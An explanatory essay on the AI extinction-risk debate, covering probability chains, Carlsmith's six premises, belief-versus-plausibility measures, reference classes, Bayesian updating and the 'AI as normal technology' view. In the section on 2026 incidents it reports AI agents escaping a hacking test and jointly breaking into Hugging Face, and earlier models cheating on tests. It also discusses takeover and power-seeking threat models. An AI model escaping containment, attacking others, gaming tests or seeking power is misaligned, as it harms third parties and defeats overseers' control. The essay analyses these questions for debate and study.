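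Researchers can test whether such reasoning is more than imitation. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, defends talk of AI motives as "useful and predictive". If a model protects the same goal across many differently worded situations, including when doing so reduces its reward, attributing the goal to it helps predict what it will do next. Imitation is the better explanation if the model protects the goal only in scenarios that resemble science fiction.

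## Speculative scenarios and long chains of reasoning

Tests can show how present models behave, but the AI risk argument also concerns machines and conflicts that nobody has seen. Accepting it means accepting some speculation, and people differ in how much they tolerate. "Tolerance for speculation" covers three attitudes, any of which a person can have without the others: willingness to imagine an unprecedented event, to estimate its probability, and to act on that estimate.

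### Imagining, estimating and acting

Some skeptics don't take the scenarios seriously enough to estimate how likely they are. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, dismisses the arguments as "sci-fi", according to Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*. People who are concerned about AI risk often make the scenarios easier to dismiss by being vague. Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, admitted that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios".

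People disagree about how much this vagueness matters. You can expect to lose to a chess champion without being able to name the winning move, so AI could be dangerous even if no one can describe how the harm would happen. Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to picture but can only lower its probability, because each detail must also turn out to be true.

Most forecasters find it plausible that AI will do serious damage. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%. But the experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by the same date at 2%, so their doubts are mostly about how large the damage will be.

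People who take AI risk seriously disagree about whether to estimate it. Hinton gives a number, though he regards all such numbers as guesses. The newsletter Big Technology calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" and won't give a number, but says it would be unwise to dismiss the fears completely.

The exact probability of extinction hardly affects what some people would do. A comment on Hanania's article about expert estimates argues that the policy should be much the same whether the chance is 2% or 17%, because either risk should be reduced by a few orders of magnitude. Others would accept the 17% estimate and still oppose a slowdown with certain drawbacks and uncertain benefits.

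### Multiplying the steps

A common objection to speculative arguments is that a chain of uncertain steps is much less likely than any single step. If the steps are independent, the probability of the whole chain is the product of their probabilities. A chain of six steps has a probability of 26% if each step is 80% likely, and 1.6% if each is 50% likely.

Forecasters reason like this about many subjects. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes an AI forecasting system that gave a 7% chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Its explanation was that the biology had to be tractable, the project had to finish in time, people had to use the treatments, and the result had to be measurable. Four requirements at just over 50% each would produce 7%, so a forecaster can reach a low figure without thinking any single requirement hopeless.

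The calculation also works backwards. The 2023 debate between skeptics and concerned participants ended with median estimates of 0.12% and 20%, a 167-fold difference. If both figures came from six equally likely steps, the skeptic would be giving each step about 33% and the concerned person about 76%. This illustrates how a difference of a little over twofold at each step can produce a more than hundredfold difference in the final estimate, although nobody in the debate is known to have reached an estimate this way.

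The difference is unlikely to be spread evenly across the six steps. Both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all cognitive work by 2100. If that counts as one of the steps, the other five average about 27% for the skeptic and 74% for the concerned person.

### When multiplication gives the wrong answer

The steps in an argument are often correlated. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and each of six steps has a 90% chance of happening if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying those figures gives a 1.6% chance that all six happen. The correct answer is about 27%, because all six happen about 53% of the time if AI is hard to control and almost never if it is easy.

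Multiplying the probabilities of several stages can give too low an estimate when the stages are connected. In August 2015 Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican presidential nominee. A 50% chance at each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance overall, but he won the nomination. One surprise doesn't refute a 2% forecast, but the stages were clearly connected, since a candidate who survives the early ones probably has strengths that will help him later.

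Carlsmith avoided this problem by estimating each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened. This is hard to do well because it means imagining a world where several surprising things are already true. Assuming the earlier steps doesn't always raise the estimate for a later one, and can lower it. Some forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute survey, for example, expected smaller AI disasters to lead to protective rules before any disaster could kill a tenth of humanity.

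There may also be several routes to the same outcome, and a chain describes only one. Three independent routes at 5% each give a combined risk of about 14%. Gulf News discusses nuclear war, engineered disease, misaligned AI and attacks on infrastructure. These routes partly depend on the same developments, such as far more capable AI, so they would tend to occur together, and the combined risk would be lower than if they were independent. Some also add to the total danger from AI without supporting the premise that AI will pursue goals of its own. In the bioweapon scenario that Gulf News takes from a RAND report, for example, people plan and carry out the attack.

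Finally, the total can depend on how finely someone divides the argument. If a critic splits a step that a person thinks has a 60% chance into three parts, the person has to give each part about 84% to stay consistent. Many people hesitate to give such high probabilities to uncertain claims, and at 70% each the total falls to 34%. Conversely, a single phrase such as "AI escapes human control" can cover several doubtful steps, and someone who estimates it as a whole may never notice them. A sensible check is to estimate the claim both as a whole and in parts. Any mismatch is a sign that at least one of the answers is wrong.

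### Carlsmith's six steps and his reviewers

Carlsmith reached his overall figure from these estimates.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| Powerful AI agents are feasible by 2070 | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% |
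| The problem grows until humanity has lost all power | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six | about 5% |

Changing the two premises at 40% could affect the result the most. If both were 80%, the total would be about 21%, and if both were 20%, it would be 1.3%. So a reader who agrees with Carlsmith about the other four premises could still reach an estimate close to the concerned group's, or one much nearer the skeptics'.

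Philosophers and AI researchers reviewed the report and gave their own overall figures. The table shows four of these figures, with the average probability per step that each would imply.

| | Overall estimate | Implied average per step |
|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 0.00002% | 8% |
| Christian Tarsney | 3.5% | 57% |
| Joseph Carlsmith | 5% | 61% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027* | 65% | 93% |
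| Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author | at least 77% | 96% |

These people all considered the same six premises, but the highest estimate is nearly four million times the lowest. Setting the argument out in steps makes it easier to see where people differ, but it didn't settle the disagreement here. Carlsmith also changed his own estimate, raising it to more than 10% by 2022.

The reviews also count against the idea that concerned people trust long arguments and skeptics don't. Thorstad worked through all six steps and estimated the probability of the conclusion. His estimate was tiny because he found the steps improbable, not because he objected to reasoning this way.

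### Refusing to give a number

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that, at least in public policy, a forecaster can try to persuade a doubter in only three ways: from past cases, from a theory, or by subjective judgment. Past cases don't help much, because nothing sufficiently similar has happened. A good theory could make up for this, as it partly does for asteroid impacts, where physics and past observations together give a usable probability. There is no comparable theory of how AI would develop and how societies would respond. That leaves subjective judgment, which is not persuasive without evidence. If two people announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for evidence before accepting the figure.

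Narayanan and Kapoor's other argument is political. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people an explanation they could accept, and that a forecaster's opinion is not enough. This matters most when a restriction would burden some people more than others, as would a ban on companies releasing models for anyone to download. Their objection is fairly narrow, since they don't object to forecasts of AI extinction as an academic exercise, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

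If critics are right that estimates of AI risk lack a sound method, the objection applies to low estimates as much as to high ones. LeCun's figure of less than 0.01% has no better method behind it than Hinton's 10–20%, so a skeptic can't dismiss Hinton's number as guesswork and then rely on LeCun's.

A government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide what to do about it. Suppose a safety measure would cost a thousandth as much as the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. On a simple comparison of costs, it is worth adopting if it lowers the risk by more than 0.1 percentage points. A government that rejects the measure is acting as if the reduction were smaller, even if it never states a figure. It can sometimes avoid making an estimate by choosing policies that would be useful anyway, such as better defences against hacking. This works well for cheap measures, but a long pause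 in AI development would be a large expense for little benefit if the danger is small, and it is hard to see how anyone could judge whether a pause is worthwhile without at least a rough idea of the odds.

### Reporting belief and plausibility separately

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, takes a middle course between giving a single number for a risk and giving none. It uses two measures from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics. In this theory, belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is 100% minus the strength of the evidence against it.

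Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. You know of one star in six sides, so your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. Only two sides are certainly not stars, so the Plausibility is 4/6. If you had to give a single probability, you might assume that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones and say 1/3. The difference between Belief and Plausibility, 3/6, is your ignorance, which the 1/3 does not show.

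An estimate of AI risk doesn't show how much of a person's view is ignorance. Lohn divides a view into evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it and ignorance, which add up to 100%, and calculates the probability of catastrophe by dividing the evidence for it by the total evidence for and against. Different mixes of evidence and ignorance could therefore have produced the 25% and 0.1% medians at the start of the 2023 debate.

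| Stated probability | Evidence for (Belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| 25% | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% |

Two of these people have the same Belief even though one states a probability 250 times the other's. They would agree that there is almost no positive evidence of catastrophe, but disagree about how strong the evidence against it is and how much is unknown. Lohn offers this as a mathematical possibility, but judging by the arguments each side made, he expects that the two groups also differed in Belief.

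The table also shows how much the estimate depends on how a person treats ignorance. Lohn's formula leaves ignorance out. Someone who instead split it evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe would raise the stated 0.1% to about 25%, and the 25% listed with the same Belief to about 50%, without learning anything new.

Over a long chain of reasoning, Belief can fall much faster than Plausibility. If a chain has six independent steps, each with a Belief of 30% and a Plausibility of 95%, the whole chain has a Belief of 0.07% and a Plausibility of about 74%. A person who asks what the evidence supports will find the argument extremely weak, while one who asks what the evidence rules out will find it hard to dismiss, and both may be describing the same chain accurately.

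The October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers found something similar. Playtech reports that only 7.8% found it not at all plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, while 9.7% expected AI's overall effect on humanity to be extremely negative. The two questions covered different outcomes and periods, but most of these researchers evidently found a disaster plausible without expecting one.

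Combining experts' estimates is harder. Suppose that two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If both assign the remainder to ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and the Plausibility is 100%, because each has some evidence for catastrophe and neither has any against it. If both treat the remainder as evidence against catastrophe, the combined Belief falls to 3% or 4%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses. The same two statements can therefore support very different conclusions unless the analyst asks the experts what they meant. AI experts are rarely independent, since they read many of the same papers. Lohn recommends a different calculation, closer to an average, for experts who are not independent.

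Lohn recommends that anyone who asks for a probability then ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it. He concedes that the answers would still be attempts to quantify something unknowable, and that analysts have had more practice with probabilities. A more serious weakness is that a scenario nobody has studied can have a Plausibility close to 100% because nobody has looked for evidence against it, so a government can't use high scores to decide which dangers deserve its money.

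### Whether the 2026 incidents changed minds

If the problem with the AI risk argument is a lack of evidence, demonstrations should help. Skeptics in structured debate said demonstrations would persuade them more than theory would. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents escaped from a test of their hacking skills and worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed incidents involving their own agents.

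Most of the skeptics who commented publicly interpreted the incidents to fit what they already thought. Guerrero-Saade, for example, was still talking about science fiction in September. Gary Marcus, who has long argued that language models lack real understanding, had warned about a year before the incidents that combining them with coding agents would be a security nightmare. He told Brangham and Norris, in *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, that the Hugging Face attack was alarming, but he put much of the blame on OpenAI's weak monitoring and still described the agents as "fundamentally not actually that smart". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, said in Amanpour and Company's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026) that the story of machines going rogue distracted from the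 real problem.

Hanania (2026), in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, examined the incident in detail and came away thinking that people were understating the case for optimism. He compares many of the more worrying incidents to crash tests on cars without seatbelts or airbags, which would damage many dummies but reveal little about ordinary driving. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who investigated the attack, drew nearly the opposite conclusion. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* quotes her as writing that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

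Pinker's September concessions about language models and poorly controlled agents are the clearest example of a partial change of mind, but years of general progress in AI may have influenced him as much as one summer's incidents did.

Why did such a dramatic demonstration do so little? Distrust of the source is one reason. Before these incidents, when Anthropic reported a cyberattack that AI had carried out almost without human oversight, LeCun accused such companies of using questionable studies to frighten people into regulation, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. Some readers of Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* dismissed the Hugging Face attack as marketing too. This is much less convincing when the victim is another company. OpenAI took days to notice the attack, and law enforcement got involved. (Platformer's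 columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.)

An incident may also fail to change a skeptic's mind because of how probabilities multiply in a long chain. The skeptic who gives each of six steps a 33% chance arrives at a total of 0.12%. If an incident proved one of those steps beyond doubt, the total would triple to about 0.37%, and the skeptic could still truthfully call the danger remote. An incident moves people much further if they think the steps are linked, so that agents which ignore one restriction are also more likely to deceive their overseers and resist control. It is rarely clear from public statements whether a person thinks the steps are linked.

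If Marcus is right that the agents succeeded because a leading company neglected basic precautions, that is also some evidence for the AI risk argument's premise that society won't prevent a disaster in time. The evidence is limited because a company can fix its monitoring after an embarrassment, and the attack doesn't show that agents could defeat people who were watching them closely.

The incidents seem to have had more effect on people who already half accepted the argument. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes how its writer found the case for extinction risk intellectually convincing in 2022, but says that it "didn't feel that real" until the attack. Chivers reports that Christiano, who had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and be made safe, announced in September that he was joining the safety team at OpenAI's nonprofit and warned that "most people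 could die". Neither was a typical skeptic, and Christiano's warning may have had other causes. The scale and audacity of the attack surprised many members of the forecasting group Sentinel, even though they knew that AI models had cheated on tests before.

Repeated surveys would be better evidence than a handful of public statements, but the surveys published so far can't show whether the incidents changed people's views. In a September poll in six Western countries, reported in Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, between 55% and 65% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Neither this poll nor the October survey of researchers has an earlier round for comparison. Both took place after Coxon's resignation, so even a measured rise in perceived risk would be hard to attribute to the incidents alone. The AI Impacts median had already doubled before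 any of these events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) updates its risk forecasts every week, but AI models make them, so they can't show whether people have changed their minds.

The most useful baseline is the Forecasting Research Institute survey of experts and superforecasters, which closed on 10 June, a month before the attack. The median expert sees a 1% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and a 5% chance if it progresses rapidly. An expert who gave these median answers and took the incidents as proof of rapid progress should move towards 5% without changing their view of how dangerous a given level of AI would be. Asking the same panel both questions again would show whether the incidents changed its expectations about the speed of AI progress, its fears about what rapid progress would bring,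 or neither.

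## Starting assumptions and the burden of proof

How much an incident changes someone's estimate depends partly on what the estimate was before. Forecasters often start from a *base rate*, which is how often something has happened in a set of similar past cases, called a *reference class*. To estimate how likely a driver is to crash, an insurer looks at past accidents among drivers of the same age in the same city. According to Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting*, the best forecasters typically begin with a base rate and then adjust it.

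Choosing a reference class is harder when the event would be new. In 2015 people wondered whether Greece would leave the euro, which no country had ever done. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, quote Tetlock's suggestion that a forecaster could treat this as a failed negotiation, a state withdrawing from an international agreement, or a forced change of currency. Each class has its own base rate. The choice is even wider with AI, and people who choose different classes can start with very different estimates of the risk before they discuss any facts about AI.

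### Three reference classes for AI

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects dozens of possible classes for the arrival of superhuman AI and derives starting estimates from them. The table shows three.

| Reference class | What Freitas-Groff estimates | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A much more intelligent species appears | Share of other species that die out because of it | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
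| An invention looks threatening | Chance that it causes human extinction | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| People name something as a possible cause of extinction, such as an asteroid | Chance that it causes human extinction within 50 years | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% |

#### Technologies that spread slowly

Someone who compares AI with electricity or the internet will expect it to change nearly everything, but over decades. Factories could buy electric motors before 1900, but the large gains in output came in the 1920s, after owners rebuilt their factories around the motors. If AI spreads as slowly, people will have time to notice dangers and respond.

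The comparison works best where mistakes have serious consequences and an institution decides whether to use the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. The comparison works less well for chatbots, which people can start using without asking anyone. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project's 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, cites a survey in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. But many people can use a tool without using it much. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

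The average speed of adoption may not matter much for the AI risk argument. The scenario in *AI 2027* needs only three early adopters: the AI companies, the government and the military. Kapoor and Narayanan grant in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to change. Slow adoption is therefore good evidence about jobs and economic growth, but much weaker evidence about a danger that could begin inside one company.

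#### Predictions of doom that failed

In 1910 some people feared that gas from Halley's Comet would poison everyone on Earth. People have predicted the end of humanity many times and have always been wrong. Someone who groups warnings about AI with these predictions will start with a near-zero estimate of the risk and won't find another warning remarkable. This is a sensible way to treat a warning that comes without an argument.

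However, the record is weaker evidence than it looks that a risk is very small. Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical rule that puts the chance of the next threatening invention causing extinction at 0.5/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of past inventions that seemed threatening when they were new and did not cause extinction. With seven past inventions this is about 6%, and with 81 it is about 0.6%, so the estimate depends heavily on whether a forecaster counts a few broad categories or many individual inventions. Even 81 inventions without an extinction don't rule out a worrying rate. If each had carried an independent 1% chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving them all would still have been 44%. Also, any record that people can look back on will contain no human extinction, however high the risk was.

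Assuming that events would follow their usual course also failed badly in early 2020. On 3 March the economist Tyler Cowen described a dispute about COVID-19 between "growthers", who extrapolated the spread of the virus, and "base-raters", who thought very bad outcomes unlikely even if they couldn't say exactly why. The AI Futures Project uses the growthers' success against people who set AI risk aside as speculative, while acknowledging Halley's Comet as a possible counterexample. But the growthers could count infections and look up earlier pandemics, whereas people concerned about AI have data on trends in its abilities, not on how often it takes over.

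#### Species that displaced others

Many people concerned about AI risk start from what humans did to other animals. Their estimate depends on which animals they count: the large ones that died out soon after humans arrived, mammals in general, or island birds after non-human mammals invaded. This explains why Freitas-Groff's range for this reference class is so wide.

The arguments for instrumental convergence are about intelligent agents of any kind, so if they are right, they should also fit the behavior of intelligent animals. To some extent they do, since humans have taken land and resources from other species while pursuing very different goals. But developers design AI systems, choose what they learn and test them before release, and no other species did this with humans. That is a reason to start with a lower estimate of AI risk than the human example suggests, unless one thinks training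 gives developers little control over an AI's goals.

Humans also took over the habitat of far more species than they exterminated. Across all the classes, Freitas-Groff's averages range from 16% to 26% for the share of human resources that superhuman AI would control, and from 0.03% to 4% for the chance of human extinction by 2070. Someone who starts from past cases should therefore worry more about losing control than about dying out. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, the economist Robin Hanson instead compares AI with later human generations, which grow richer and more capable and ordinarily displace their elders from positions of power, even without a violent revolution.

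Narayanan and Kapoor think such reference classes are no evidence of whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Another objection is that each side will answer the other with the class it prefers, which forecasters call reference-class tennis. Freitas-Groff replies that the exercise still shows which class a person has to rely on to reach a high or low estimate. That is useful but doesn't settle much. Different ways of combining the classes put the chance of extinction by 2070 anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, which is roughly the gap between LeCun's and Hinton's estimates.

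### How starting points survive shared evidence

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change an estimate. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the danger is real / probability of the evidence if it isn't).

Suppose a skeptic and a concerned person hold their groups' median estimates from the start of the 2023 debate, 0.1% and 25%. Both learn something that is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. The skeptic's odds go from 1:999 to 10:999, which is about 1%. The concerned person's odds go from 1:3 to 10:3, which is about 77%. Both gave the same evidence the same weight, yet the gap between them grew from 25 percentage points to 76.

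| How the evidence bears on the danger | Skeptic | Concerned person | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times likelier if there is no danger | 0.001% | 0.3% | 0.3 |
| 10 times likelier if there is no danger | 0.01% | 3.2% | 3.2 |
| No evidence yet | 0.1% | 25% | 24.9 |
| 10 times likelier if the danger is real | 1.0% | 77% | 76 |
| 100 times likelier | 9.1% | 97% | 88 |
| 1,000 times likelier | 50% | 99.7% | 50 |
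| 10,000 times likelier | 91% | 99.97% | 9 |

In every row, the concerned person's odds are 333 times the skeptic's. Alarming evidence at first widens the gap between their probabilities, and narrows it only when there is an enormous amount. Reassuring evidence narrows the gap at once, although a person at 3% may still want a great deal done. The choice of reference class has similar effects. Someone who began at 0.005%, the average for alleged extinction threats, would be at about 0.05% after the same tenfold evidence, while someone who began at 6.7%, the average for displaced species, would be at about 42%.

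The table applies only if the two people agree on how strong the evidence is, and they often don't. Suppose some AI agents break out of a test. The concerned person may think this is ten times more likely if advanced AI is dangerous than if it isn't, while the skeptic may blame poor monitoring and think it equally likely either way. The skeptic then stays at 0.1%, and no number of similar incidents will bring their estimates together until they agree on what such incidents are evidence of.

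The evidence also has to be independent. Ten news reports about one attack count as one piece of evidence, and three attacks that exploited the same weakness count for less than three unrelated attacks. Both people must also start with a probability above zero. Multiplying zero by any number gives zero, so someone who has ruled out extinction by AI altogether can't learn from evidence that it is coming.

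If shared evidence about AI is scarce, people might instead trust whoever has forecast other things well. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a 2024 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, makes the point that probabilities let people track who consistently predicts AI progress accurately. For very small risks, such tracking hardly works. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who is just as good but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet they calculate that a standard scoring rule would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which of the two was better. (They assume that the two answer different questions. On the same questions, something like a hundred thousand would be enough, but no human forecaster answers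 that many either.)

### Bensinger's four mindset disagreements

In 2023 Rob Bensinger, who writes from the concerned side and expects disaster himself, asked why machine-learning researchers did so little about a danger that many of them rated as serious. In a 2022 survey, 48% of researchers who had recently published at two leading conferences gave at least a 10% chance that the long-term effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. Bensinger thinks that few researchers have a confident argument that things will go well. Most, as he sees it, assume that things go well by default and that nothing needs to change until there is overwhelming evidence to the contrary. He traces this to four differences in mindset:

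1. Some people try to make conservative predictions, and others try to make conservative decisions. Bensinger borrows an example from Yudkowsky about a toll bridge. Someone forecasting its revenue should cautiously assume half the expected traffic, but the engineer should assume ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks.
2. Some wait for a fire alarm, meaning a clear signal that everyone will recognise, and others act before one. Bensinger expects the signs to stay arguable, like smoke under a door, while everyone tries to look calm and waits for someone else to move first.
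3. Some treat advanced AI as one more machine-learning system, and others allow for properties that no earlier system had. The Go program AlphaGo was harmless, but this is reassuring only if later AI resembles AlphaGo in the ways that matter.
4. Some think of extinction abstractly, as something from myths and films, and others think of it concretely, as the death of everyone they know. Psychologists call these far and near modes of thought.

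One reader replied that this list treats skeptics as if they shared Bensinger's picture of the world and had made poor choices within it. The reader suggested that many researchers doubt an abstract argument is evidence at all when no data bear directly on its conclusion. These researchers may not seriously consider extinction by AI, and the number they give in a survey may not be a belief they act on. The survey's response rate was also only about 17%. If the reader is right, the 48% contradicts the field's behaviour less than Bensinger thinks.

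Skeptics can also use each contrast to support their own position. Overestimating traffic when designing a bridge wastes some steel but does not make the bridge more likely to fall, whereas many skeptics think heavy restrictions on AI would leave people less safe. People who warn that no clear alarm will ever come should be able to say what would count as evidence of safety. Assuming that advanced AI will be unlike earlier systems also involves choosing a reference class. Vividly imagining one's family dying can make a danger seem more likely than it is.

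Bensinger says AI shouldn't get major attention as an extinction risk if extinction is very unlikely, so he isn't asking anyone to act on a tiny chance of an enormous loss. His criticism applies to people who would put the risk at 10% but act as if it were zero, not to a skeptic who has thought about it and arrived at 0.1%.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor have worked out the assumption of continuity in more detail than anyone else in this debate. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They use the title phrase to describe present AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it. They expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades, and think people can stay in control of it without drastic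 policies or technical breakthroughs.

The prediction rests on a sequence of stages, which Narayanan applies to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides named after the essay. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as an AI code editor. Individuals start using the products, and finally organisations, laws and habits adapt. A better model speeds up the first stage but can't by itself make a hospital reorganise or a parliament change the law. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so people can intervene at many points.

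"AI as Normal Technology" predicts slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, so news about models should hardly affect its theory. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor were therefore puzzled when interest in their essay rose after the disappointing release of GPT-5. By the same reasoning, they don't think a breakthrough should count against them. The theory is still testable, even though no model release can refute it. They accept that it will have failed if, within a decade, someone develops and deploys AI that can do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply.

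A reader can accept Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument without accepting their argument about safety. They think people can control AI through auditing, monitoring and limited access, without first solving alignment. The AI Futures Project agrees that such methods are valuable while AI is near the human level, but expects them to fail later. It compares the problem with computer security, where a good password will stop an ordinary criminal but not a determined foreign intelligence service. If AI never becomes that capable an opponent, Narayanan and Kapoor may well be right, so this part of the dispute depends heavily on the first premise of the AI risk argument.

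#### From 2025 to November 2026

The position has changed most on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor gave it little space because they thought obstacles outside the laboratory would remain however good the technology became, but they conceded that achieving it would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong. By July 2026 this concession was part of the thesis. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference, called the framework correct "unless and until" a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement occurs.

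Narayanan still doesn't expect a sudden break. In a note the same year, he used software engineering as the precedent. AI came to write nearly all the code at many companies, yet they still needed engineers, shipped software only moderately faster and couldn't clearly show that users were better off. He calls the same pattern the "default expectation" for AI research. But he warns that fully self-directed AI research could upset the balance that keeps people in control, and he thinks regulating it would be better than limiting computing power.

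In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation built on these ideas. It sorts responses to AI by two questions: whether people take seriously AI's power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the obstacles to that transformation. Many AI company leaders and some of the industry's strongest critics take only its power seriously, and expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. Defenders of the status quo take only the obstacles seriously. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both seriously. If AI speeds up drug discovery, for example, clinical trials will still take years, so they would also ask how to make the trials faster.

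They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and institutions to determine how fast the effects follow. They also plan to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. Their first results favour their view, since expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had written. But these results cover only current agents, and they intend to repeat the tests with better ones. A different result could overturn their position, even though it began by treating AI's technical progress as secondary.

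### What the two camps agree on

In July 2025 a two-day workshop brought together people from both camps, including Kapoor and one *AI 2027* writer, to look for strongly held disagreements about the near future. To their surprise, they found none. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement from November 2025, lists eleven points that Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* writers accept.

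In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the two sides agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until it can do virtually everything people can, and that it would stop being one if it reached that level within a decade. They think AI might soon match experts on most existing tests but still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably in 2029. They regard alignment as unsolved, want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and would not give AI autonomous control of critical systems. They agree that a rapid, secret jump in capabilities would be dangerous, although only the *AI 2027* side expects self-improvement to produce a rapid jump.

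Under Bayes' rule, an event that both camps expect with the same confidence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and can't change the odds between their theories. This helps explain why several eventful years have done so little to settle the dispute. Surprises can be more informative. Both camps expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with AI suggests that this was too cautious. The *AI 2027* camp had accepted the forecast "only barely", so the surprise favours them, though not by much. The full automation of AI research would be a better test, because one camp expects progress to accelerate dramatically afterwards and the other expects new bottlenecks.

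### Two burdens of proof

The joint statement also recommends independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. People who disagree widely about the future can support the same precautions because believing a claim and preparing for it require different amounts of evidence. Few people who leave a building when the fire alarm rings think it is probably on fire. Officials confused the two standards early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when many said there was no good evidence that masks worked and didn't suggest wearing them anyway. Even if the evidence was too weak to justify believing that masks worked, they cost little enough to recommend as a precaution.

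How much evidence a precaution needs depends on its cost, including any harm it does. A safety measure that costs a thousandth as much as the catastrophe has to lower the risk by more than 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. If it would remove a tenth of the risk, the probability of catastrophe has to be above 1%. The concerned person's estimate of 25% meets that threshold, but the skeptic's 0.1% does not. If the measure cost only a hundred-thousandth as much as the catastrophe, the probability would only have to be above 0.01%, and both should support it, even though neither thinks a catastrophe is more likely than not. Hanson, for example, finds that arguments that doom will come soon require too many unlikely factors, but he is happy to back cheap measures such as secure operating systems for AI training and insurance against robots taking most jobs.

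In their original normal-technology essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether it is actually zero and further research could find out. Astronomers faced such a risk in early 2025, when they gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor place catastrophic misalignment in this category and make reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy. The AI Futures Project doubts that the category is coherent, and objects that being very uncertain about a danger is no reason to act as if one were certain of being safe. Waiting was reasonable with the asteroid because astronomers knew when it might hit and knew that better measurements would come first, but nobody knows either of these things about AI.

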